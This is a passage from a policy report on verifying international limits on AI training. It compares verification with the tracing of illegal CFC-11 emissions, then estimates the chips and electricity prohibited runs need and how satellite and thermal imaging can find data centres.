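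The investigators posed as buyers, according to *Factories in China still using illegal ozone-depleting CFCs* (2018), an Agence France-Presse story published by Firstpost. Producers and traders told them that most Chinese foam makers used the banned gas. PlasticsToday's *Surge in atmospheric CFC-11 levels points to illegal Chinese use* (2018) included a photograph in which a staff member at one firm, Dacheng Desheng Chemical, shows barrels of it. Dacheng is a county in Hebei, one of the two provinces that the air measurements later pointed to.

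These admissions provided company names and a description of the prohibited act, which the atmospheric data could not. But salesmen have reasons to exaggerate how common an illegal product is, and their admissions were not chemical evidence. To get chemical evidence, EIA sent foam samples from companies it had already investigated to an independent laboratory, and the tests confirmed the presence of CFC-11. EIA announced the results in *Montreal Protocol Must Adapt Fast to Crack Down on Illegal Ozone-Killer CFCs* (2018).

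The inquiry was much less reliable on the scale of the violation. Global Insulation's *Investigation links chlorofluorocarbon rise to Chinese foam producers* reported that 18 of the 25 companies EIA had contacted were using CFC-11. That is 72%, but EIA was looking for offenders, not sampling the industry at random. EIA's *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China* calculated that illegal use from 2013 to 2017 may have created a bank with the warming effect of almost four billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. At the conversion rate in the same statement, this is more than 800 Gg of CFC-11, or over 160 Gg a year. All developing countries together never reported making as much as 50 Gg in a year. The extended air analysis put the addition to eastern China's bank at no more than 112 Gg by 2019. That figure excludes the parts of China outside the stations' range,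 but EIA's estimate was very probably several times too high.

The companies' statements identified some of those responsible for the violation, which the air measurements could not do. The statements gave a poor idea of the total, but the measurements showed that the violation was large. The global study had pointed to eastern Asia, and rigid foam had long been the main use of CFC-11, which helped EIA a good deal in deciding where to look.

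Emissions began to rise in 2013, the year the treaty first restricted the supply of HCFCs in developing countries. Many foam makers had replaced CFC-11 with HCFCs, which do less damage to the ozone layer. The scientists writing in Dialogue Earth thought some producers may have gone back to CFC-11 because they were unwilling to switch to the next generation of substitutes.

### China's response and the fall in emissions

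China accepted that illegal production and use had taken place. According to a later EIA statement, the authorities identified cases during investigations that followed the July report. The China Plastics Processing Industry Association called on companies to boycott illegal blowing agents. The government carried out inspections in late 2018 and 2019 and announced stricter enforcement.

The inspectors found far less CFC-11 production than the air measurements implied. Estimates of unreported production worldwide range from 25 to 100 Gg a year for 2013–2018, and nobody has publicly identified plants that could have made that much. The producers may have been small and mobile, or may have closed before the inspectors arrived. Investigators therefore identified only some of the companies responsible, and had more success with those that used the gas than with those that made it.

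Emissions from eastern China fell quickly. By 2019 they were 5.0 ± 1.0 Gg a year, 10 ± 3 Gg less than in 2014–2017 and slightly below the 2008–2012 level. The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the hemispheres narrowed again, to 2.1 ppt in 2019, and that autumn CFC-11 at Mauna Loa no longer rose and fell with other pollutants from Asia. These changes came before the pandemic slowed the economy in 2020.

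Eastern China accounted for 60 ± 30% of the global fall, about the same as its share of the rise. Emissions elsewhere probably fell too, in places that remain unidentified.

Exposure and enforcement probably finished a decline that had already started, and they may have prevented a recovery. In eastern China, emissions of carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12 dropped one to two years before those of CFC-11, which suggests that production was already declining during 2017 and 2018. The global study did not come out until May 2018. Some plants may have closed earlier for other reasons, or because word had spread after NOAA scientists discussed the puzzling slowdown at two conferences in 2016.

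The violation will also go on adding CFC-11 to the air. Only 17% to 50% of the gas escapes while workers blow the foam, depending on the type of foam, and the rest leaks out later. By the start of 2020, illegal production worldwide had added somewhere between 90 and 725 Gg to the bank, the stock of CFC-11 still held in foam and other products.

### Two cases in which attribution stayed weak

Foam makers adopted HCFC-141b as a substitute for CFC-11, and the treaty is now phasing it out as well. Its global emissions rose by 3.0 ± 1.2 Gg a year between 2017 and 2020 while reported production for uses that release the gas was falling, a pattern similar to that of CFC-11. Western and colleagues (2022) applied the same kind of analysis to find the source in *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021*.

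A global rise of 3 Gg a year in emissions of another gas, less than half the rise in CFC-11 from eastern China, was too small to trace by the same method. In the regions with adequate monitoring, which included eastern Asia, north-western Europe, the United States and Australia, emissions had changed by −2.3 ± 4.6 Gg a year. The error was larger than the global rise, so eastern China could have been responsible for all of it or none. These regions also produced only about 30% of global emissions, so the source could easily have been somewhere else. The team also could not tell whether the gas came from unreported production or from old refrigerators being scrapped, which would be legal.

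In *Continued emissions of the ozone-depleting substance carbon tetrachloride from eastern Asia*, Lunt and colleagues (2018) estimated that the region emitted an average of 16 Gg of carbon tetrachloride a year between 2009 and 2016, with a range of 9 to 24 Gg. Most of it came from eastern China, and a new source seemed to have appeared in Shandong after 2012. The timing and location fit those of the illegal CFC-11, but they do not prove a violation, because carbon tetrachloride is also used lawfully as a raw material for other chemicals.

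The treaty exempts feedstocks on the assumption that only about 0.5% of production escapes. For carbon tetrachloride, that would have been about 1 Gg worldwide in 2014, a small fraction of what eastern Asia alone emitted. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, argue that feedstock emissions in general are higher than the treaty's negotiators assumed. If they are right, much of the excess comes from legal factories that leak, and an illegal producer in the same province would be very hard to distinguish from them.

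### Gaps in the monitoring network

In response to the 2019 study, EIA pointed out that scientists could not locate the remaining emissions because other parts of the world had too little monitoring. Governments now agree that this is a problem but have not agreed on how to solve it. In November 2026, the parties to the Montreal Protocol met in Kigali and discussed new stations in poorly covered regions, particularly in the global South. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, they discussed financing, data sharing and liability but could not settle the arrangements for potential host countries, and they adopted no decision. A host government may also worry that its station will produce evidence against its own industry or a neighbour's, although the Secretariat does not mention this.

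The parties also failed to agree on measures to improve licensing and reporting and to combat illegal trade. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, coordinates much of the world's atmospheric monitoring. Its *Expanding the Watch* explains that a trust fund supports projects for new observations, but money is limited, and the fund's advisory committee weighs proposals against what is available. In September 2026 the WMO warned that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery was disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

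*Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses air measurements to show that China's CFC-12 emissions have continued to fall since 2020. Because CFC-12 is a by-product of making CFC-11, this is some indirect evidence that large-scale CFC-11 production has not resumed. The treaty's next full scientific review, the *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due at the end of the year and will update the estimates for all the controlled gases. Its executive summary is already out.

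The Kigali meeting also discussed a still unexplained mismatch between measured emissions of HFC-23 and the emissions countries report. HFC-23 is a very powerful greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product of making HCFC-22. The parties asked their scientific panel for more analysis and encouraged, but did not require, countries to share emissions estimates based on air measurements.

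## Calculation: how many chips and how much electricity a prohibited run needs

The size of a training run in FLOP largely determines how many chips it needs and how much electricity they use. The calculation can therefore start from the run itself, whereas the scientists who traced CFC-11 had to work back from a signal to its source. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts the training of recent leading models at around 10^26 FLOP. A run of that size would need about 29,000 H100 chips for 100 days and draw about 38 megawatts (MW).

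### From FLOP to chips and megawatts

The number of chips depends on the total work and on how fast each chip does it:

chips = FLOP / (peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds)

A chip's utilisation is the share of its peak speed that it reaches in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. An H100 can do at most 1.98 × 10^15 FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers, and half that with the more precise 16-bit numbers. A reasonable figure for its speed in practice is 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, which is 20% of the 8-bit peak and 40% of the 16-bit peak.

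At that speed, one H100 does about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP in 100 days (8.64 million seconds), so a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 29,000 of them. Two more formulas give the electricity:

facility power = chips × power per chip, including overheads

energy = facility power × hours

If each chip accounts for 1.3 kilowatts (kW) on average, 29,000 chips draw 38 MW and use 90 gigawatt-hours (GWh) over the 2,400 hours.

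The 1.3 kW figure is close to Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. An H100 draws at most 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies this by 2.03 for the other hardware around the chip, by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, and by 0.75 because average draw during training is about three-quarters of the peak, which gives 1.28 kW. Without the last factor, peak draw is 1.7 kW per chip, so the owner of 29,000 H100s would have to build cooling and a power supply for about 49 MW, although the average metered draw would be 38 MW.

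The assumed speed is less certain. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and it assumes 246 million H100-hours in its estimate of the energy used. Together these figures imply 5.6 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s per chip, 40% faster than the figure above. At that speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 20,000 H100s, 26 MW and 62 GWh. The Grok 4 figures come largely from vague public statements by xAI, so they are a weak check. But a skilled violator working with 8-bit numbers could probably use about 30% fewer chips and 30% less electricity than the table below shows for H100s.

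Newer chips also reduce the power a run needs. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, uses Nvidia's B200, which does about 2.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100. The campus has about 824 MW of computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), and a capacity of about a million H100-equivalents, or 0.82 kW per H100-equivalent. Adjusting for cooling and average load at the rates in Epoch AI's *Methodology* and its Grok 4 estimate gives 0.87 kW, a third less than for an H100. The table uses the same assumed utilisation for both chips.

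| Size of run, over 100 days | H100s | Power with H100s | Energy with H100s | B200s | Power with B200s | Energy with B200s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | 0.38 MW | 0.9 GWh | 120 | 0.25 MW | 0.6 GWh |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | 3.8 MW | 9 GWh | 1,200 | 2.5 MW | 6 GWh |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 38 MW | 90 GWh | 12,000 | 25 MW | 60 GWh |
| 10^27 FLOP | 290,000 | 380 MW | 900 GWh | 120,000 | 250 MW | 600 GWh |

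The proposed bans start at thresholds ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, so the smallest prohibited run could need anywhere from 0.25 MW to 380 MW. At the low end, 290 H100s would use as much electricity as about 300 average American homes.

A violator without access to the best chips would be easier to notice because its run would need more electricity. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own Ascend chips, has 170 MW of computing equipment, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is 2.1 kW for each H100-equivalent, about two and a half times as much as at Abilene. With the same allowance for cooling and average load, a run of 10^26 FLOP on Ascend chips would draw about 64 MW. Export controls on advanced chips therefore make a secret Chinese run easier to detect as well as more expensive.

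The table also leaves out the energy a developer uses before the final run. Ostrovsky reports that final training runs made up less than a quarter of research and development computing at OpenAI and at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest went to experiments, failed attempts and models the companies never released. A violator inventing a new model might therefore use at least four times the energy in the table, though one that copied a published training method could skip much of this work.

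### Longer runs draw less power

Doubling the length of a run halves the chips and power it needs but leaves the total energy unchanged. On H100s, a run of 10^26 FLOP would use 90 GWh whether it drew 125 MW for 30 days, 38 MW for 100 days, 14 MW for nine months or 10 MW for a year. A patient violator can therefore weaken any signal that depends on the site's size, such as its heat or grid connection, but would still be billed for the same total amount of electricity.

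Commercial developers have a reason not to stretch their runs too far. If a run must finish by a fixed date, making it longer means starting earlier, with worse algorithms and worse chips. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year, the same rate that Scher and colleagues cite, and that the computing power a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.35. Together that is a factor of 4.05. For a fixed budget, the value of a run lasting T years is then roughly proportional to

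T × 4.05^(−T)

which is greatest when T = 1 / ln(4.05), or about 8.6 months. This matches Epoch AI's central estimate for the longest worthwhile run, which has a range of 6 to 14 months. Leading developers' runs have grown longer by a factor of about 1.4 each year since 2020, and on that trend they would reach the limit around 2027.

A violator racing against others would face the same limit. Extending a run beyond about nine months would increase the number of chips needed to reach a given ability by a given date. But the limit depends on how fast the technology improves, and a treaty might slow that improvement. If the ban on algorithm research that Scher and colleagues propose worked and only chips kept improving, the best length would rise to 1 / ln(1.35), or 3.3 years. Over three years, a run of 10^26 FLOP would need only about 2,600 H100s and 3.4 MW. A successful treaty could thus make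 slow, low-power runs more attractive, although inspectors and informants would also have three years to find one.

### The signal shrinks each year

Only better hardware reduces the power needed for a run of fixed size. The energy efficiency of AI chips improves by roughly 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, so the electricity needed for 10^26 FLOP should halve about every two years.

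The signal from training a model to a given ability shrinks much faster, because the number of FLOP required also falls. With a threefold gain from algorithms and a 1.4-fold gain from chips, the power needed drops by a factor of 4.2 a year. A training run that now needs 38 MW for 100 days would need about 9 MW after one year, 2.1 MW after two and 0.5 MW after three. These figures are uncertain, since Epoch AI's range for algorithmic progress runs from twofold to sixfold a year. They also assume that the violator can buy new chips. If strict supply controls limited it to its old H100s, the power needed would still fall to 1.4 MW after three years. Controlling chips slows the decline in the signal, but most of the decline comes from algorithms, which are much harder to control.

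Lawful AI computing is growing quickly. The compute used to train leading language models has risen about fivefold a year since 2020, and the power needed to train them has roughly doubled each year. Since 2024, according to Epoch AI, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months. Because capacity is growing faster than power, a run of fixed size draws less power over time, and an observer has to pick it out from a growing number of similar loads.

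### Splitting a run between sites

In conventional training, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and works on its own examples, and all the groups average their adjustments after every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion weights) this way over home internet connections would take about 5,000 years.

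DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, makes the exchanges much rarer:

1. Each site starts with the same weights and trains on its own data for many steps, in some tests as many as 500, without contacting the others.
2. It calculates how far its weights have moved from the starting point.
3. The sites average these changes, and an "outer" optimiser updates the shared weights. It uses momentum, so changes that keep pointing in the same direction count for more.
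4. Every site takes the new weights and starts again.

Exchanging updates only once every 500 steps cuts the traffic by a factor of 500. Later versions also spread the traffic out by sending the model in pieces while training continues. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for sites to wait for one another. A central program merges whatever updates have arrived and gives more weight to sites that have processed more data.

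Google DeepMind has used this version to train a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States. The links between the regions carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing connections between data centres can usually provide (Douillard 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo*). In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for conventional training.

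*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes what is probably the largest training run over the ordinary internet so far. The run trained a model with 72 billion weights on 1.1 trillion tokens (fragments of text). Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so the run used roughly 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half the lowest proposed threshold for a ban. An average of 17 participants contributed at a time, and each was expected to have at least eight B200 chips. To save bandwidth, they sent only 64 of every 4,096 changes in the weights, at very low precision, and carried the rest over to later rounds, which cut traffic by a factor of more than 146. After every 20 minutes of training, the exchange took about 70 seconds, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time. The model did about as well on standard tests as Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023, but the comparison is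 loose because the two were trained on different data.

Eight B200s draw about 17 kW, as much as 14 American homes. Smaller machines can also take part if the sites divide the model as well as the data. *Agora* (2026) describes a run in which 330 participants, mostly with consumer graphics chips, trained a model with 8.6 billion weights in 40 days. The run took only about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, but no participant needed equipment that would look unusual in a private home.

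### The cost of splitting

Splitting a run across sites takes more compute because copies of the model trained separately diverge, and averaging their changes loses some of what each has learned. Epoch AI estimates, using results from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025), that going from one site to eight is equivalent to losing a factor of 1.5 in compute. If the loss keeps growing at the same rate, n sites need n^0.195 times as much compute as one, or about six times as much for 10,000 sites. The table applies this formula to a 100-day run on H100s that matches a single-site run of 10^26 FLOP.

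| Sites | Compute needed | H100s in total | H100s per site | Power per site | Total energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1× | 29,000 | 29,000 | 38 MW | 90 GWh |
| 8 | 1.5× | 43,000 | 5,400 | 7.1 MW | 135 GWh |
| 100 | 2.5× | 71,000 | 710 | 0.92 MW | 220 GWh |
| 1,000 | 3.8× | 111,000 | 110 | 0.14 MW | 350 GWh |

Spreading the run over 100 sites makes each site's signal about forty times weaker, but the violator has to obtain two and a half times as many chips and pay for two and a half times as much electricity. The run therefore becomes harder to detect by searching for buildings but easier to detect by tracking chips or spending. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, similarly warn that sites with around 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large run, and recommend tracking chips instead of hoping to find secret data centres.

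The formula may overstate the efficiency lost by splitting a run across sites. Using eight groups of chips, Douillard, Rush and colleagues got an average score of 64.1% on standard tests, against 64.4% for conventional training. They also report that the method compares better as models get larger. But their benchmark runs used at most about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of 10^26, and nobody has published a test with hundreds of sites at that scale. The figures for 100 and 1,000 sites are therefore extrapolations, and the true loss could be higher or lower.

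The newest methods could also make a site's electricity use look less like training. In one experiment, Douillard, Rush and colleagues kept four groups of chips running throughout and added up to twelve more groups whenever spare capacity was available, imitating a day-night cycle. The run finished in 62% of the usual time with no clear loss of quality. They also mixed two generations of Google's chips in one run. A violator could do the same with old chips that do other work by day and sit idle at night, so an observer could not rely on seeing a new building with a constant load.

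Some kinds of further training are even easier to spread across distant machines. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers to a problem and is then trained to favour the better ones. Generating the answers takes much of the computing, and separate machines can do it with a slightly outdated copy of the model. Epoch AI reports that INTELLECT-2, a 2025 project by the company Prime Intellect, coordinated the output of more than 800 machines this way. This matters for the strictest proposal, which bans further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP, an amount that 29 H100s could reach in 100 days.

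Epoch AI doubts that training over the internet will catch up with the leading developers this decade. At the end of 2025, the largest such runs were about 1,000 times smaller than Grok 4, and although they were growing 20-fold a year, volunteers would struggle to gather enough chips. A state would not have that problem, since it could spread chips it already owned across a hundred ordinary buildings. Many verification plans would not cover such sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), for example, concentrates on uses of thousands of chips for several months, though it lists large, scattered collections of chips among what inspectors would have to rule out.

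### Compared with the largest runs and data centres

Grok 4 was still the largest run in Epoch AI's records in July 2026. It used 310 GWh, an average of about 130 MW if it lasted 100 days. The biggest sites have since grown to several times their size, so larger runs have probably taken place, but developers seldom publish the size of their runs.

A separate hidden site for a run of 10^27 FLOP would need about 290,000 H100-equivalents, roughly the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre in June 2025, according to Epoch AI. A site for a run of 10^26 FLOP would need less than a third of the capacity Colossus 1 had in September 2024. In November 2026, the AI data centre with the most computing capacity was its successor, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, with about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. The largest by power was the New Carlisle campus that Amazon runs for Anthropic in Indiana,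 with about 1,037 MW of computing equipment.

A run inside one of the largest declared sites would be much harder to notice. If each H100-equivalent does 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s, Colossus 2 could complete 10^27 FLOP in 26 days, 10^26 in under three days and 10^24 in about 40 minutes. The last figure is unrealistic because a small model cannot make good use of a million chips at once. A violator would more likely use some of the chips for longer. A run of 10^26 FLOP over 100 days would occupy 2.6% of them. Epoch AI expects only 80% of its outside estimates of a site's computing power consumption to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a 2.6% difference would be far too small to see.

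## Satellite and thermal images: finding data centres from above

A forbidden run inside one of the largest declared data centres would not change how the site looks in satellite images. A separate secret site is easier to detect because it needs its own cooling equipment, which usually stands outdoors. Analysts can probably recognise an undisguised site as small as about 10 MW if they are looking at the right building. Finding that building is harder, and so far they have relied mainly on news reports, permits and company statements.

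### What gives a data centre away

From above, the main hall of a data centre looks much like a warehouse or a factory. Epoch AI, which keeps a public survey of large AI data centres, tells them apart by three kinds of equipment around the hall:

- Cooling units are rectangular boxes with fans on top, on the roof or beside the walls.
- Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in regular rows along the building.
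- A substation connects the site to the grid. In the United States it looks like a grey slab covered with boxes and cables. In China a building often encloses it, and only the cables show.

The combination of these features is stronger evidence than any one of them, since hospitals also have backup generators and factories also have substations. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, adds that a hall of similar size with only lorries and loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse. The halls themselves vary too much to be reliable evidence. For example, Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio includes weatherproof tents, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

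Analysts can identify the equipment in images with 50 cm pixels, but they need 30 cm or better to count the small fans on an air-cooled chiller. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have 10-metre pixels, which are too coarse to show the equipment but fine enough to show cleared land and new roofs.

Images are especially useful for following construction. The Emirati company Khazna announced in October 2024 that it was building a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, but an image from that May had already shown two fenced construction yards there. In April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but the Federation of American Scientists found unfinished foundations in an image from earlier that month, and the steel was still going up in August.

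Most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, so an observer could have many months of warning before training begins. But builders install the cooling and the substation near the end. In May 2024, the Ajman site looked like any other building site.

xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data centre in Memphis, but photographs taken from a chartered aircraft in spring 2025 showed 35. After residents complained, xAI began to remove the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. The excess was easy to detect because the photographers knew where the site was and what to count.

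### From fans to megawatts

The cooling has to remove nearly all the heat that the machines produce, so its size indicates how much power a site can use. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model predicts a unit's capacity from its type, the number and diameter of its fans and the floor area it takes up. Two formulas then give the electricity:

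IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power the computing equipment draws. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the facility's total power capacity divided by its IT power capacity. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for other owners, unless it has better information.

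One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their combined capacity, as estimated by the model, is 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit document lists the water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute. At the standard industry rates of 3 gallons a minute per ton of cooling and 4,396 watts per ton, that flow corresponds to 211.7 MW, which is close to the model's estimate. If the cooling overhead were 1.1, the IT power would be 191 MW, and with a peak PUE of 1.2 the building could draw up to 230 MW.

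The Omaha permit confirms the size of the cooling plant but not how much electricity Google uses. A satellite image does not show how fast the fans are turning, and according to Epoch AI, average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity.

Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so an estimate of 100 MW implies an 80% range of roughly 71 to 140 MW. Its cooling model's results were between 77% and 118% of the other figures it had for comparison, such as estimates from the number of chips. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model to fit those same figures, so the errors at new sites are probably larger. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a cooling unit's real capacity could be half or twice the model's prediction. For Colossus, estimates from the cooling equipment ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure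 of 300 MW.

Mistaking one type of equipment for another can cause a much larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, applied its cooling-tower model and estimated 1.5 GW. The analysts realised this was unrealistic for a building of that size, but they might not have noticed a smaller error of the same kind.

Other evidence helps narrow the range. Six estimates of the power capacity of each building at OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. Some of these estimates came from direct reports of the site's capacity, which nobody would publish for a secret site.

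Estimating computing capacity from power is also harder at a secret site. When Epoch AI does not know which chips a data centre contains, it infers them from the owner's recent purchases. If the owner is unknown, 100 MW of IT power could support about 122,000 H100-equivalents at Abilene's efficiency, or only 48,000 at that of Huawei's Horinger site.

### How analysts find the sites

In late November 2026, Epoch AI's survey covered 96 data centres with 15.1 GW of IT power, an average of 157 MW each. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that these data centres held 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. 404 Media reported 15% for November 2025, so coverage roughly tripled in a year.

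The 46% figure is not the chance of finding a secret site. Most of the survey's leads come from company announcements, news outlets, other databases and social media, all of which a violator would try to avoid. The missing 54% does not consist of failed searches, though, because Epoch AI gives priority to the largest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. It warns that many data centres below 100 MW could together hold a significant share of the total.

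Satellite images have been most useful when a public source has already narrowed the search to a small area. Epoch AI's analysts knew from the *New York Times* that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi, and had read that some were in Madison County. They searched images of the county, found freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. In Ohio, they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while searching a business park for a Meta data centre.

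The Federation of American Scientists thinks that without such a lead, it may not be feasible to find even very large data centres, because the buildings can be too generic. Cost is another obstacle for private researchers. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so a single set covering all of China's 9.6 million square kilometres would cost at least $144 million. Governments with their own satellites would not have to buy the images, and they could skip most of the empty land, but people or software would still have to examine the images.

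The CFC-11 scientists found much of their evidence in existing records from Gosan and Hateruma, once the global trend gave them a reason to look. Satellite companies' archives may likewise contain images of a secret site under construction, and analysts could search them once an informant or a gap in the chip records pointed to a region.

### The 10-megawatt limit

Software could examine far more images than people can. The Federation of American Scientists calls automated detection "primarily conceptual at present", but Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published a classifier for satellite images in 2025. The classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in the available sample and missed all four smaller ones (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW). Koopmanschap and Barten base their 10 MW detection limit on this classifier alone.

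This is weak evidence for a precise limit. The largest site the program missed was 3.2 MW, and the test included no sites between that and 10 MW, so it cannot show where between the two detection starts to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many sites were above 10 MW. If there were only ten, a program that misses a quarter of such sites would still have about a one in eighteen chance of finding them all.

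They give no false positive rate either, and even a low one would matter. If the program screened 100,000 large industrial buildings and wrongly flagged 1% of them, it would produce 1,000 false alarms, about as many as there are data centres above 10 MW in the world. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis, and that intelligence agencies or a more determined search might find smaller sites.

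Cooling equipment gives a better reason to expect sites to become harder to see somewhere between 10 MW and 1 MW. The table shows the cooling equipment that a site of each size would normally use. Its chip counts assume that each H100 draws 1.7 kW at peak, including overheads, so they are lower than those of Koopmanschap and Barten, who equate 10 MW with about 10,000 H100s.

| Site capacity | H100s | Largest run in 100 days | Usual cooling | Where else it is found |
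|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 5,900 | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly very large buildings |
| 1 MW | 590 | 2 × 10^24 FLOP | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, mid-size offices |
| 0.1 MW | 59 | 2 × 10^23 FLOP | A few small air-conditioning units | Ordinary commercial buildings of all kinds |

Cooling towers are economic only above about 5 to 10 MW. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 3% of smaller buildings. A 10 MW data centre can fit into about 2,000 square metres, so it would be a fairly small building with the cooling of a very large one.

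The owner of a 10 MW site could use air-cooled chillers instead, as Abilene does on a much larger scale. But each chiller removes only about 1 MW of heat, so the site would need ten or more, and a row of them beside a small hall would also look odd. A 1 MW site needs only one or two, which would not stand out. At 0.1 MW the installation fits into a 12-metre container, and its outdoor units resemble the packaged air conditioning on 43% of American commercial buildings. Aircraft and drones can take sharper pictures from better angles, but these do not help if the equipment is the same as an ordinary building's.

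A violator of the proposed treaties would not find it very hard to stay below the 10 MW limit. Scher and colleagues' ban on training new models starts at 10^24 FLOP, and a run of that size lasting 100 days needs a site with a peak capacity of only about 0.5 MW. Their ban on further training of an existing model starts at 10^23 FLOP, which needs a tenth of that capacity. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 5 MW. Only the bans at 10^27 FLOP put the smallest violation well above the limit, at roughly 490 MW. A run of 10^26 FLOP would need 49 MW at one site, but a violator could keep each site just below the limit by splitting the run between eight sites of about 9 MW each.

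### What thermal images add

Practically all the electricity that a data centre uses turns into heat, which makes thermal imaging seem an obvious way to find one. But a thermal camera measures infrared radiation from surfaces, and only a small part of the heat leaves that way. At ordinary outdoor temperatures,

extra radiation ≈ 5.7 watts × area in square metres × temperature difference in °C

A 2,000-square-metre roof that is 10 °C warmer than its surroundings therefore radiates about 0.11 MW more than an equal area of those surroundings. If the site draws 10 MW, this is about 1% of its heat. Moving air and water carry off nearly all the rest, and the warm air hardly shows up in a thermal image. The image can show that a roof or cooling unit is warm, but it is a poor measure of the site's power consumption. Sunlight can deliver 2 MW to the same roof at midday, so images taken at night are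 easier to interpret.

Resolution also limits what thermal satellites can detect. The public Landsat 8 satellite has a thermal resolution of 100 metres, so a 2,000-square-metre hall fills only a fifth of a pixel. If the hall's roof were 10 °C warmer than the ground around it, the whole pixel would appear about 2 °C warmer, and a dark car park could produce the same reading. A large campus, such as the planned 100,000-square-metre site at Ajman, is easier to see because it covers the area of ten pixels.

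The British company SatVu launched a much sharper thermal satellite, HotSat-2, on 30 March 2026. The company says it can take images day and night at a resolution of 3.5 metres. If so, the same small hall would cover about 160 pixels, and analysts could probably tell a warm cooling tower from the roof beside it. A single 5.5-metre fan would be one or two pixels wide. Cloud blocks the view at either resolution.

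Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images and video from drones to determine when a known data centre started operating and what kind of cooling it has. But a drone has to fly close to the building, and a state with something to hide would not allow that. The Federation of American Scientists expects HotSat-2 to pick up useful heat signatures from data centres but leaves the research to others, so there is little public evidence of how well satellites can do the same job as drones.

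Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for buildings whose temperature stays within a narrow range throughout the day, since the chips run and need cooling constantly. This would require several images taken at different hours. Cryptocurrency mines and cold stores also run around the clock, so a steady temperature would narrow the list of candidates but not show what a building is for. It also would not distinguish training from inference, because both warm the roof in the same way.

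Thermal images may be more useful for confirming that a known data centre has shut down than for finding a hidden one. If a treaty required a shutdown, repeated images of a cold roof and cold chillers would be good evidence of compliance. Analysts would already know where the site was and how warm it had been in operation, so they would not have to pick it out from thousands of other buildings.

### Hidden and disguised sites

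Some data centres are hard to recognise even though their owners are not hiding them. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, yet one building can hold tens of thousands of the company's own Trainium chips. Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover these buildings. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips draw more power in less space, but a secret project might accept a less dense layout than a commercial one would.

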